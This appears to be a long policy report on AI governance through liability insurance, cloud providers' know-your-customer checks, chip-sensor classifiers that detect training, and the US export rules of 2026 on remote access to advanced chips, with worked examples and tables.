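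Logs matter most once there is a claim. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers control accumulation by excluding losses that begin with a fault in an upstream model. To apply the exclusion, an insurer must determine whether the error came from the model or from the customer's own software. An investigator might send the same request directly to the model and see whether the error recurs. This is possible only if somebody kept the request and the same version of the model is still running.

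Courts generally expect an insurer to prove that an exclusion applies. If an insurer adopted the exclusion without requiring logs, a customer who kept none could therefore be better off than one whose careful records showed that the upstream model was at fault. Trout and colleagues want insurers to require logs from the start and to make a forensic report a condition of settling major claims.

### Can insurance make AI safer?

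The argument that insurance can govern AI has three premises: insurers can observe the precautions their customers take, they can charge careful customers less, and customers respond by taking more care. If all three hold, losses should fall without a regulator having to write detailed rules.

Nuclear insurers met the first premise by employing engineers to inspect power stations. Private compute may suit inspection better than rented compute. A hospital that runs a downloaded model in its basement can let an engineer examine the server, test the model and read the logs without asking anyone else. An insurer, like a buyer, can insist on this without a law. But it cannot easily establish that it has seen everything. A developer could show the insurer a well-run cluster and leave out another where it trains riskier models.

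Offshore compute is harder to inspect because the customer often has no right to let anyone in. Tarn Diagnostics could open its office in Lyon to an underwriter but not the data centre in Johor. The data centre's owner presumably has property insurance, and that insurer may have inspected the wiring and cooling, but it has little reason to ask what the tenants' models do. Tarn's insurer may not know the building's address.

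The record in other industries is encouraging for the second premise. Trout and colleagues report that nuclear insurers have varied premiums by up to about 40 per cent based on engineers' findings, and that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25 per cent for good security. Nuclear insurers also had very little data, but their estimate of about one serious incident in every 400 years of a reactor's operation turned out to be roughly right. A government study at the time estimated one in every 20,000 years.

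Reactors change slowly, though, and an insurer knows which reactor it is insuring. AI insurers hope to make up for missing claims data by testing each system repeatedly. That could work for the hospital's server, where the engineer can check which model is installed. With resold access, the reseller could switch models and the customer could still keep the discount.

The evidence for the third premise is the most mixed. From the 1980s, American malpractice insurers shared claims files with anaesthetists, who used them to develop safer practices. Doctors who adopted these practices paid 15 to 25 per cent less for insurance. Deaths under anaesthesia fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s. Trout and colleagues say the programme is widely regarded as a major reason for the fall, though monitoring equipment also improved over those years.

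Cyber insurance is the closer precedent, but a less encouraging one. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose 2025 study CSIS summarises, concluded that insurers competed on price instead of demanding better security, and that they may have helped finance attackers by reimbursing ransoms. Trout and colleagues cite in response a German survey in which insured companies' cyber losses rose by about 70 per cent over four years, compared with 250 per cent across the economy. But companies that buy cyber insurance may already have been more careful, so the comparison cannot show that insurance made them more careful.

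Customers also have to need the insurance. The companies with the largest private clusters are among the richest in the world and can pay many losses themselves. According to CSIS, OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered a "captive", an insurance company that a business owns and uses to insure itself. A captive is unlikely to impose precautions that its owner dislikes. A small company renting chips abroad to avoid attention can go uninsured. Insurance therefore has the most influence over the ordinary businesses in between, which need cover to win contracts but are seldom the ones regulators worry about most.

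### Compulsory cover, public backstops and disclosure

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has called for compulsory liability insurance for AI companies, modelled on nuclear power. Companies could then no longer go uninsured, although the law would also have to specify whether a captive insurer counts. An example from shipping suggests that such a rule can work across borders. In 2012, according to CSIS, the United States and its European allies cut off tankers carrying Iranian oil from liability insurance. Nearly every major oil port requires that insurance, so shipowners refused the cargo and Iran's exports fell sharply.

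Models don't enter ports, so a similar rule for AI would have to apply where a company sells its model, as the EU AI Act does. The rule would not apply to a developer that used a model privately or released it for free. It could also fail if insurers refused to offer enough cover, which is a real possibility because the new policies pay at most $50 million.

A public backstop, in which the government pays losses above a certain level, is meant to solve that problem. American law has three layers of cover for nuclear accidents: about $500 million from private insurers, about $13 billion from the industry collectively, and then the government. CSIS prefers this structure to the US backstop for terrorism, as do Trout and colleagues, who describe the terrorism backstop as a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has encouraged risk-taking.

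CSIS also explains why the nuclear scheme would be difficult to copy. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, at known locations and under a single regulator. A faulty AI model could cause losses at thousands of businesses, and officials would need records of which model each business had been running to decide whether the losses had one cause. A backstop could also discourage insurers from looking for shared suppliers, because the government would bear the largest accumulated losses. It would make sense to offer the backstop only to insurers that report which models and data centres their customers depend on.

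Requiring disclosure as a condition of cover is the cheapest of these remedies, and insurers could begin without new legislation. A policy could require the customer to name its model, its host and any resellers, report changes, keep logs and allow tests. Many customers would not know all the answers. An insurer could still cover them, but pay less for losses that began with a supplier they had not named. In the 1,000-policy example, a $100,000 limit for such losses would reduce the cost of the hidden supplier's failure from $400 million to $40 million. The limit would also give each customer a reason to press its reseller to name its suppliers.

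Independent inspectors could check the answers. CSIS recommends that governments license organisations to verify AI systems, and Connecticut will license up to five in a voluntary trial from July 2027. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea, funded the CSIS report. Gabriel Weil, a law professor and one of Trout's co-authors, objects that developers would choose and pay their own inspectors, as banks did with the agencies that rated their mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Licensing may reduce that conflict of interest, and an insurer could avoid it by choosing the inspector itself.

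Competition is probably the larger obstacle. An insurer that asks many more questions about data centres than its rivals will lose customers to them. Trout and colleagues want reinsurers, which insure the insurers, to demand minimum standards from every insurer. Regulators and market authorities could do the same. In July 2019, Lloyd's ordered its insurers to state in every policy whether it covered cyberattacks, and phased the rule in so that no insurer had to make the change alone.

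## Checks by cloud providers on customers and their workloads

Cloud providers already hold some of the facts that insurers, buyers and regulators struggle to obtain, because they need them to bill their customers. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Egan and Heim proposed that the United States require providers to check the customers who rent the most computing power. Heim and colleagues extended the idea in 2024 to the workloads those customers run.

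### The case for using cloud providers

The argument has four premises:

1. Developing the most capable AI models takes thousands of chips, so there are few customers to examine.
2. Developers rent many of those chips, so a company other than the developer has a record of their use.
3. The provider can estimate how much computing a customer did, and whether it was training or inference, without reading the customer's code or data.
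4. Governments can require providers to check customers, report them and cut them off.

If all four hold, officials can check what many developers tell them by dealing with a few large companies. Egan and Heim also see an advantage over export bans, because a provider can suspend a rental at any time, while a government cannot recall a chip once it is abroad.

Governments already use other private companies in this way. Airlines, for example, must verify passengers' identities and sometimes refuse to let them board. Heim and colleagues describe four roles for a cloud provider. As a securer, it protects its buildings, machines and networks to prevent the theft of customers' models. Present defences would probably stop most opportunistic attackers but not state-backed hackers. As a record keeper, it records who used how much computing power, and investigators can request this information after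 an incident. As a verifier, it checks who the customer is and whether the work matches what the customer declared. As an enforcer, it refuses jobs or closes accounts. It might, for instance, refuse a large training run until the developer proves that it has told the government about it. Providers can easily close an account, but they cannot identify and stop a particular model without seeing the customer's code or data.

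Security and record keeping help a cloud provider's business, but questioning a large customer or turning one away costs it money. Providers would probably neglect to do either unless officials enforced the requirement. The history of American banking supports this. According to Egan and Heim, regulators did not enforce the reporting rules in the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985.

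### A know-your-customer check, step by step

Halden Models, an invented start-up in Oslo, wants to rent 20,000 H100s from an American cloud provider to develop a language model. The provider follows Egan and Heim's scheme, and the government has set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP.

The provider first establishes that Halden exists by collecting its name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and list of directors, and comparing them with government registers. It then identifies Halden's beneficial owners and records their dates of birth, nationalities and home addresses. Halden also has to explain in general terms what it wants the chips for and whether it will sublet any.

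Once the work begins, the provider counts chip-hours, the unit it already bills in. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10^26 FLOP is about 70 million chip-hours, which Halden would use in 146 days. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at levels such as 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold, which Halden would reach after 73 and 117 days. A provider that did not measure utilisation might assume that the chips always ran at peak speed and calculate that Halden had reached the threshold after only 58 days.

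The count also includes failed experiments and trial runs. Egan and Heim estimate that developing a model can take two to four times as much computing as the final training run, so Halden could pass the threshold even if no single model comes near it. A high chip-hour count is therefore a good reason to ask a customer questions, but it is poor evidence that the customer has broken a rule.

Because Halden ordered 20,000 chips at the start, the provider would finish the identity checks before signing the contract. The count matters more for customers that grow. If one of them reached the threshold without passing the checks, the provider would end that customer's access. Egan and Heim expect few such cases, since most customers will either stay far below the threshold or plan to exceed it from the start.

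The provider reports customers who match a high-risk profile set by the government, not every customer who reaches the threshold. The profile might include being on a US trade blacklist, having money from an unclear source, or requesting far more computing power than today's leading models needed. If Halden's main investor turned out to be a shell company, the provider would report Halden and could demand an explanation before continuing the service.

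### The American proposal of January 2024

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed a much broader scheme, under which American cloud companies would have to verify the identity of every foreign customer, including people who sign up for a free trial. Under the text reproduced in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, a provider would have to obtain the customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and beneficial owners before opening an account. It would also log the IP addresses from which the customer managed the account. The provider would keep these records for at least two years after the customer closed or last used the account, and certify its procedures to the Commerce Department every year.

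A provider would also have 15 days to report a deal with a foreign customer that could result in the training of a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. The report would estimate the number of operations, give the start and end dates of training, name the type of chip and describe how the customer protects the model from theft. The duty would begin when the provider has "knowledge" of the deal. Simpson Thacher's *BIS Publishes Proposed Rule Imposing “Know Your Customer” and Reporting Requirements* (2024), a law firm's memorandum, notes that this includes having reason to know, so a provider could not excuse itself by ignoring obvious signs. The proposal left the technical definition of a large model to later rules. Civil penalties could reach $250,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater.

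Each foreign reseller would need a written identification programme of the same standard. The American provider would certify the programme annually and give the Department a copy within ten days of a request. If the provider knew that a reseller had not corrected a failure, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days. A reseller whose customer trained a large model would report this to the provider, which would pass the report to the Department within 30 days of the transaction.

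These rules would have filled some of the gaps in a chain of resellers, because a broker could not have bought American cloud capacity without recording who used it. But the text has no separate procedure for a reseller's own resellers, so the provider would have depended on its direct reseller to check them.

The proposal has not become a binding rule, as far as public records show. A March 2025 copy of AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as not yet enacted. By then President Trump had revoked the 2023 executive order that was the basis for the training reports, though the identity checks also rested on an order he signed in January 2021. A draft bill from January 2026, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), would make the Commerce Department require identity checks on foreign customers. This suggests that the 2024 proposal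 was still not in force, since the bill's sponsors would otherwise have had little reason to draft it.

### Customer checks on chips sold to China

Some customer checks are a condition of buying chips. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, officials review applications to export Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. The exporter must describe how the company receiving the chips will keep military users and other barred parties from logging in remotely. The exporter must also list the intended remote users located in, or with an ultimate parent company in, China, Macau, Russia, Iran, Belarus, Cuba, North Korea or Venezuela.

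If the recipient rents the chips out, the conditions also cover the models its customers train. Nobody may transfer the parameters of such a model to a user not disclosed in the application unless the Bureau agrees. This goes further than an ordinary customer check, which ends with the rental.

The rule does not require anyone to count chip-hours or report training runs. The list covers the users whom the recipient intended to serve when the exporter applied, so it may soon be out of date. The exporter largely depends on the recipient for the names. The Bureau says it will routinely confirm the certifications, but a Chinese company might need Beijing's approval before showing its records to American investigators.

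| | Egan and Heim's scheme | 2024 proposal | January 2026 chip rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The cloud provider | The American provider or its foreign reseller | The company receiving the chips |
| Which customers | Those near or above a compute threshold | Every foreign customer | Remote users of the exported chips |
| What officials receive | Reports on high-risk customers | Annual certificates and reports on large training runs | A list of certain remote users and a description of the checks |
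| Status | Academic proposal | Never made final, as far as records show | Took effect in January 2026 |

### Recognising training from a chip's sensors

A customer's stated purpose is hard to verify from an identity document. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) investigated whether a chip's own sensors could help. They took nine readings once a second, including power draw, temperature, memory use and data traffic. Nvidia's chips already produce these readings, and collecting them does not measurably slow the work. The readings contain none of the customer's code or data.

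The researchers made 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200 used in data centres. Of these, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. They used the readings to build a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories. It distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy on runs that were not used to build it.

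Training takes about three times as much computation as inference for the same amount of text, and so uses more energy, which helps to explain the result. But the experiment was tiny by the industry's standards, using about 117 chip-hours in total and no more than eight chips at once, so it is unclear how well the classifier would work on a cluster like Halden's.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured one H200 chip from the outside, by clamping a probe around its power cable and sampling the current 10 million times a second. Their classifier sorted five-second recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for AI models it had not been trained on.

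| | Built-in sensors | Outside power probe |
|---|---|---|
| Published | June 2026 | September 2026 |
| Hardware tested | Nine GPU models | One H200 |
| Evidence | 1,404 runs | 930 five-second recordings |
| Categories | Training or not | Training, inference or non-AI |
| Accuracy | 98.2% | 97% |
| Physical access | Not needed | Needed |

The two percentages come from different tasks, so they do not show which method is better. The more important difference is who controls the measurement. A cloud provider runs the software that reads its chips' sensors, so it can reasonably trust the results when it checks a tenant. But if the owner of the chips is under suspicion, an inspector would be relying on the owner's software. The inspector's own probe avoids this problem, but somebody has to install it and probably stay on site. Disguising a workload makes both methods less accurate.

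### Ninety-nine correct flags and 303 false ones

Whether an accuracy of 98.2 per cent is high enough to act on depends on how common training is among the jobs a provider examines.

Rahman and Tajdari report a recall of 98.9 per cent, which is the share of training that the classifier caught. Its false-positive rate, the share of other work that it wrongly labelled as training, was 3.06 per cent. Suppose a provider applies it to 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are training. The provider would receive

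100 × 0.989 ≈ 99 correct flags

9,900 × 0.0306 ≈ 303 false flags.

About a quarter of the 402 flags would be correct. If the provider sent all of them to the government, it would report some 300 customers for work such as forecasting the weather or answering users' questions. Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high, given the consequences of wrongly reporting a customer.

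The calculation treats each job as a single test. Rahman and Tajdari measured their rates on 30-second stretches of readings, and a month-long job contains 86,400 of these. If the errors were random, a provider could nearly eliminate them by combining the results. But a simulation that resembles training in the first minute may well resemble it all month, in which case combining the results would not correct the error.

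Narrowing the search first helps more. If only 150 of the 10,000 jobs use enough chips to interest a regulator, and 90 of those are training, the same classifier would give about 89 correct flags and two false ones. The provider would ignore ten small training jobs, as the regulator intended. Heim and colleagues recommend first identifying the clusters capable of frontier training, then asking their customers to declare the work, comparing the declarations with the readings, and investigating when the classifier is unsure.

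Providers could probably begin with data they already have. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and learned that companies often collected such data to improve their services. Confidential computing might one day let a customer prove which data it used, or which safety test it ran, without disclosing its files, but this use has not yet been shown to work in ordinary operation.

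### Companies that own their chips

The premise about renting holds for OpenAI and Anthropic but fails for a company such as Meta that trains on its own clusters.

Both proposals would extend the duties to companies' internal computing. Egan and Heim concede that this would probably need new legal authority in the United States. Internal checks would also be less credible than checks on outside customers. If Google's cloud division checked Google's own laboratory, for example, both would answer to the same chief executive. Outside inspectors or sensors that the owner could not alter would be more credible, though Rahman and Tajdari leave it to others to build the tamper-resistant hardware that such sensors would need.

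Renting computing power does not always produce an independent record, because the provider may compete with its customer. SpaceX, for example, rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic while developing competing models. If SpaceX had to monitor Anthropic's training, it would learn roughly when Anthropic was preparing a new model and how much computing power Anthropic had used. A law requiring such checks would therefore have to stop providers from sharing the results with their own AI developers.

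The premise that dangerous AI needs many chips has limits too. Egan and Heim accept that a few less advanced models already raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons, but they leave those models to other safeguards. They also expect the right threshold to change as developers learn to train with less computing power. Improvements made to models after training also weaken the premise.

### Work split among providers

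Halden could also rent its chips from several companies. If it divided a workload at the threshold equally among three providers, each would count only a third of the threshold and none would reach the 50 per cent warning. Banks call this structuring. When American law required them to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, some customers broke up their payments to avoid the reports, and Congress eventually made the practice a crime.

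Heim and colleagues suggest that providers measure the speed of a customer's cluster as well as its total use. If Halden rented 20,000 chips from each provider in turn for seven weeks, each would see a cluster powerful enough for a reportable run, even though Halden's total use with that provider stayed low. Measuring speed would not reveal the run if Halden rented a third of the chips from each provider at the same time. The providers could then detect it only by combining their information. Rahman and Tajdari cite research by Seferis and Fist, who argue that split training is detectable if each company can recognise training on its own chips.

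The providers could identify shared customers without showing one another their customer lists. Egan and Heim point to private set intersection, a cryptographic method in which two companies compare encrypted lists and learn only which entries appear on both. The method finds only exact matches, so if Halden signed one contract itself and another through a subsidiary with a different tax number, the lists would have no entry in common. To catch such cases, the providers would have to compare ultimate parents or beneficial owners. A match would still only identify the customer, and the providers would then have to add up its chip-hours.

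The 2024 proposal would have encouraged this kind of cooperation. Providers that joined a consortium for sharing data while protecting privacy would have had a better chance of exemption from the identity rules, though not from the training reports.

Antitrust law is an obstacle to sharing customer information among cloud companies, because competitors who know who is buying and how much could divide up customers or keep prices high. Egan and Heim recommend official guidance or, if necessary, legal protection for a narrow exchange of this information. They cite a cybersecurity precedent in which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that well-designed sharing of threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

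A government office could avoid most of that problem by collecting the totals itself. But each provider would then have to report customers well below the threshold, because the office could not know in advance which customers had contracts elsewhere. Setting the reporting level at perhaps a tenth of the threshold would catch a run split among three companies without including every small customer.

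### Privacy and cost

Heim and colleagues expect privacy law to cause few problems for a scheme aimed at frontier developers. The EU's data-protection rules protect individuals and usually place fewer limits on information about companies. But beneficial owners' names, home addresses and identity numbers are personal data. A threshold would limit the collection of this data to the owners of a few companies, whereas the 2024 proposal would have extended it to any foreigner with a cloud account.

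That breadth drew much of the criticism. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), from the Washington think tank ITIF, agreed with the goal but argued that the proposal would be ineffective, create privacy risks for customers and make American providers less competitive. i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, warned of harm to users and ultimately to national security. The coalition had a clear interest in the outcome because its members would have had to comply, but a small web host does have less to spend on checking identities than Microsoft, which has itself called for a know-your-customer scheme.

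Taking readings from a chip is less intrusive than inspecting the customer's files, but Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical measurements of chips to recover the design and even the parameters of AI models. A provider or inspector would therefore need rules on how much detail to record and when to delete the readings. One reading a second may be enough to recognise training, and presumably exposes much less than ten million readings a second would.

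Customer checks can become expensive, as they have for banks. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial firms in the United States spent $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. A scheme for the largest AI developers would cost far less because there are so few of them. Egan and Heim give $50 million as the estimated cost of training GPT-4, so a $100,000 check would have added only 0.2 per cent. The same check would be out of proportion for a student renting one chip. Egan and Heim suggest a light identity check for all cloud customers and a thorough investigation only for those above the threshold.

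### Customers who go elsewhere

A customer that dislikes a provider's questions can look for another provider. Egan and Heim warn that if the United States acted alone, it could push customers towards countries with weaker rules and reduce its influence over the market. They want an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989 to set standards against money laundering. The task force publishes lists of countries with poor safeguards, and its members examine customers from those countries more closely. The United States could offer a similar standard for computing power and, as a last resort, withhold chips from countries that refused it.

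The case of INF Tech, the Shanghai start-up that rented about 2,300 chips in Jakarta from Indosat, suggests that much would depend on such cooperation. The 2024 proposal would not have covered the rental even if it had been in force, because Indosat, an Indonesian company that bought its own hardware, was neither an American provider nor a reseller of an American cloud. The same is true of Datasection, the Japanese company whose chips Tencent reportedly uses. The United States eventually turned to export licences to cover rentals of this kind.

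Even if Indonesia had adopted its own version of Egan and Heim's scheme, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have missed INF Tech for about 500 days, the time its cluster would need to reach that total at 40 per cent utilisation. A light identity check on every customer would have recorded INF Tech's name and ultimate parent before it used any chips, though American officials would still have had to ask Indonesia for the record.

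## Licences for remote access to advanced chips

Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required export licences for many of the chips that Chinese companies use remotely in foreign data centres. Customer checks by American cloud providers could not cover a rental between a Shanghai start-up and an Indonesian telecoms company. Export law could cover such a rental because the chips came from the United States, but American officials had said for years that renting out a chip does not count as exporting it.

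### Why renting was not exporting

US export rules apply to goods, software and technology that leave the United States or are later transferred between foreign owners or countries. When a company in Shanghai rents a server in Jakarta, the server stays in Jakarta. The company sends it data and a program and receives the results.

The Bureau of Industry and Security advised in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network fell outside its rules, and repeated the advice in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the Bureau also did not count a foreigner's use of a program on an American server as an export, as long as the user could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

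The advice had odd results once developers began to train AI models on rented chips. An exporter needed a licence to send 1,000 H100s to a company in Beijing, but the company could rent the same number in Malaysia without anyone needing a licence. The research firm Rhodium Group, in *All In*, described the chip controls of October 2023 as "inching toward regulating chips-as-a-service". The United States took three more years to regulate these services.

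### Earlier attempts to close the gap

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025), in January 2025, its last month in office. The rule extended chip licensing to the whole world and added a control on the parameters of certain advanced models. It would have restricted rentals mainly by limiting how many chips most countries could import. SIA (2025), the American chip industry's association, objected that the rule imposed country-by-country quotas on "a vast array of mainstream computing products", whatever their use. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, but left the text in place for another 18 months.

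That left exporters unsure whether the Bureau had also stopped enforcing an older requirement, which the Diffusion Rule had moved to a different part of the regulations. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau, even if the company itself is somewhere else.

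The Bureau answered on 31 May 2026. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026), another law firm's summary, reports that the requirement had remained in force throughout. According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026), data centres that had received chips without the necessary licence could keep using them until further notice. The guidance dealt with companies that receive chips, so a Beijing company's subsidiary in Singapore could still rent access to chips it could not buy.

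On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Bureau regulate foreigners' use of controlled items through the internet or a cloud service (Latham & Watkins, *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, 2026). Two Republican and two Democratic senators sponsored a Senate version (Mondaq, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). The Senate does not appear to have passed either version. In mid-November, lawmakers were trying to add several export-control measures to the annual defence bill (Wen, *US chip curbs put South-east Asia's data centre ambitions to the test*, 2026). If the Act does not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

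The Act would still matter after the November rule, because that rule concerns data centres abroad. A Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia does not appear to need a licence under the rule. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* describes the Act as extending export controls to some foreign use of computing power located in the United States.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

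The new rule is an "interim final rule", meaning it took effect before the public could comment. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that the Commerce Department relied on a 2018 export law to skip the usual consultation on the 132-page rule. The public can comment until 19 January 2027.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

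Renting a chip is still not an export in itself. But under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), anyone who exports an advanced chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that it will be used in certain data centres. These are data centres that will provide a significant amount of computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. Officials decide each application on its merits.

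In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it from a deliberate failure to ask. A server maker that sells 5,000 chips to a tiny Malaysian company could not protect itself by not asking about the company's customers. The rule also calls for exporters and data centres to carry out "robust due diligence", including on indirect ownership. The words "directly or indirectly" extend the requirement to rentals through a broker, though a broker makes it easier for the data centre's operator to claim ignorance.

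A "significant" amount is more than 12 million aggregate TPP, the measure of chip speed in US export rules. The total can come from one data centre or from several "linked" ones, which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as one. The firm advises operators with several sites to work out whether officials would count those sites together.

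The rule also applies when the use of a chip changes after delivery. Suppose an operator in Oslo buys 1,000 H100s for Norwegian customers, and two years later rents most of them to a Chinese company. US export rules treat a change of use or user within a foreign country as a transfer, even when the chips stay in place, and this transfer would need a licence. Whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator, must apply, even if they took no part in the original sale.

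Data centres that were already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they will "face future export restrictions". That wording suggests that the Bureau is relying mainly on operators' need for more chips, which gives it a practical threat against foreign companies that American courts might struggle to reach. Morrison Foerster adds that the rule makes "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier rentals, so operators who believed their contracts were lawful may still face a dispute.

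Commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop or posts on social media, are exempt. The Bureau says they do not pose the same threat to national security.

Under a separate requirement, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if the data centre has no Chinese customers. The Bureau considers the risk of diversion (the movement of chips to a place or user that their export terms forbid) unusually high in these countries. Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States can receive chips there without a licence if the exporter files reports, which Stan says are monthly.

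The two requirements lead to different results for similar deals.

| Transaction | Licence under these requirements? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A US server maker ships 1,000 H100s to a Norwegian operator with European customers | No | Norway is not one of the five countries, and no customer has a Chinese parent |
| The Norwegian operator rents 800 of them to a Beijing company's Singapore subsidiary | Yes, for the operator | The use has changed, and 800 H100s exceed the threshold |
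| It rents the subsidiary 500 instead | No | 500 H100s are below the threshold |
| It rents the subsidiary 800 to recommend videos | No | Recommender systems are exempt |
| The server maker ships 1,000 H100s to a Malaysian operator with only Malaysian customers | Yes, for the server maker | Malaysia is one of the five countries |
| It ships them to an American cloud company in Malaysia with no Chinese customers | No, if it files the reports | The recipient has its headquarters in the United States |

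If the American cloud company in the last example later rented 800 H100s to a Chinese customer, it would, like the Norwegian operator, need a licence, because its exemption covers only the requirement for the five countries.

### How many chips make 12 million TPP

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) introduced TPP, the product of a chip's peak speed and the bit length of its operations. If a chip supports several bit lengths, the exporter uses the highest result. Multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third counts as two operations. The calculation excludes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data. Nvidia's advertised speeds often include sparsity, which doubles them, so an operator who used those speeds would overestimate the TPP.

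An H100 performs about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. A B200, a newer Nvidia chip, has a TPP of about 36,000. If aggregate TPP is the sum of the chips' individual ratings, as the name implies, the threshold comes to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 333 B200s.

In describing the threshold, Wiley refers to computing power supplied to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to power supplied to "companies". If the limit applied to each customer separately, ten Chinese companies could each rent 700 H100s in the same building without a licence, but only one could if it applied to their combined use. A cautious operator would count its Chinese customers' computing power together until the Bureau says otherwise.

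The threshold measures speed, whereas the European and Californian thresholds for AI developers measure the total size of a training run. To compare them, divide 12 million by 16 bits, which gives 750,000 trillion operations per second, or 7.5 × 10^17. At 40 per cent utilisation, a cluster of that speed would reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in

10^25 ÷ (0.40 × 7.5 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^7 seconds,

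or about 386 days. With 8-bit numbers it might take half as long. California's threshold of 10^26 would take more than ten years at 16 bits.

A Chinese company therefore could not train a frontier model in any useful time on a single cluster just below the limit. It could fine-tune an existing model or run one for many users. If the aim is to prevent frontier training, the limit leaves a wide safety margin, but it also requires licences for many customers who could never attempt such training.

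The 2,300 Blackwell chips that INF Tech rented in Jakarta have a TPP of about 40,000 each, or 92 million in total, which is nearly eight times the threshold. Under the new rule, the American server maker that supplied them would have needed a licence even if it had not known about INF Tech, because Indonesia is one of the five countries.

A limit on speed is practical because an operator can calculate from the contract whether it needs a licence, without counting chip-hours. But a customer could split its order. A Chinese company that rented 750 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators would have 7,500 chips, enough to reach 10^25 FLOP in about 39 days if they worked together efficiently. Connecting them for one training run might turn the sites into linked data centres, but the operators might not know about one another, and none would have a reason to apply for a licence.

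### What officials would learn

The Bureau should learn from an honest licence application who the customer and its ultimate parent are, where the chips are and how much computing power the customer will have. American officials could not easily have obtained these facts about INF Tech. The Bureau could demand more as a condition of approval, as it did in January 2026 when it required exporters of H200s to China to list certain remote users.

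Licence applications due by the February deadline could provide the first official count of large Chinese rentals. King's highest estimate of the total is more than ten times the lowest, so even a partial count would be an improvement. The count would leave out customers below the threshold, recommender systems (which are exempt), tenants who left before the deadline, and operators who risked not applying.

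The recommender exemption is the one part of the rule that depends on what the customer is computing, and it may be hard to check. ByteDance and Alibaba both run very large recommender systems and train language models. If one of them rented 20,000 chips for recommendations, the operator would need some assurance that it was not also using them to train a language model. Researchers' sensor-based classifiers can distinguish training from other work, but recommender systems need training too. The operator might have to rely on the customer's word or ask to see much more of its work than customers usually allow.

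Officials would not learn from any of this whether a model is safe. The rule selects customers by where they or their parent company are headquartered. Without a licence for remote access, a provider in Norway could rent 50,000 chips to a Toronto company with no Chinese owners that was training a model to find software vulnerabilities. The provider would need a licence to rent 800 H100s to a Chinese hospital chain that used them to read X-rays. Neither customer would have to send the Bureau safety test results. The rule also creates no duty to report AI incidents, so INF Tech would not have to tell the Bureau if its model misdiagnosed patients in Bangkok.

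Buyers and insurers would gain very little from these licences. US law generally keeps export licence applications confidential, so a hospital could not look up its software supplier. It could ask the supplier for evidence that the data centre running the software has a licence. This would be useful because a data centre that loses access to new chips may not be able to serve its customers for long, but it would not show how well the software reads scans.

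### The case for the rule

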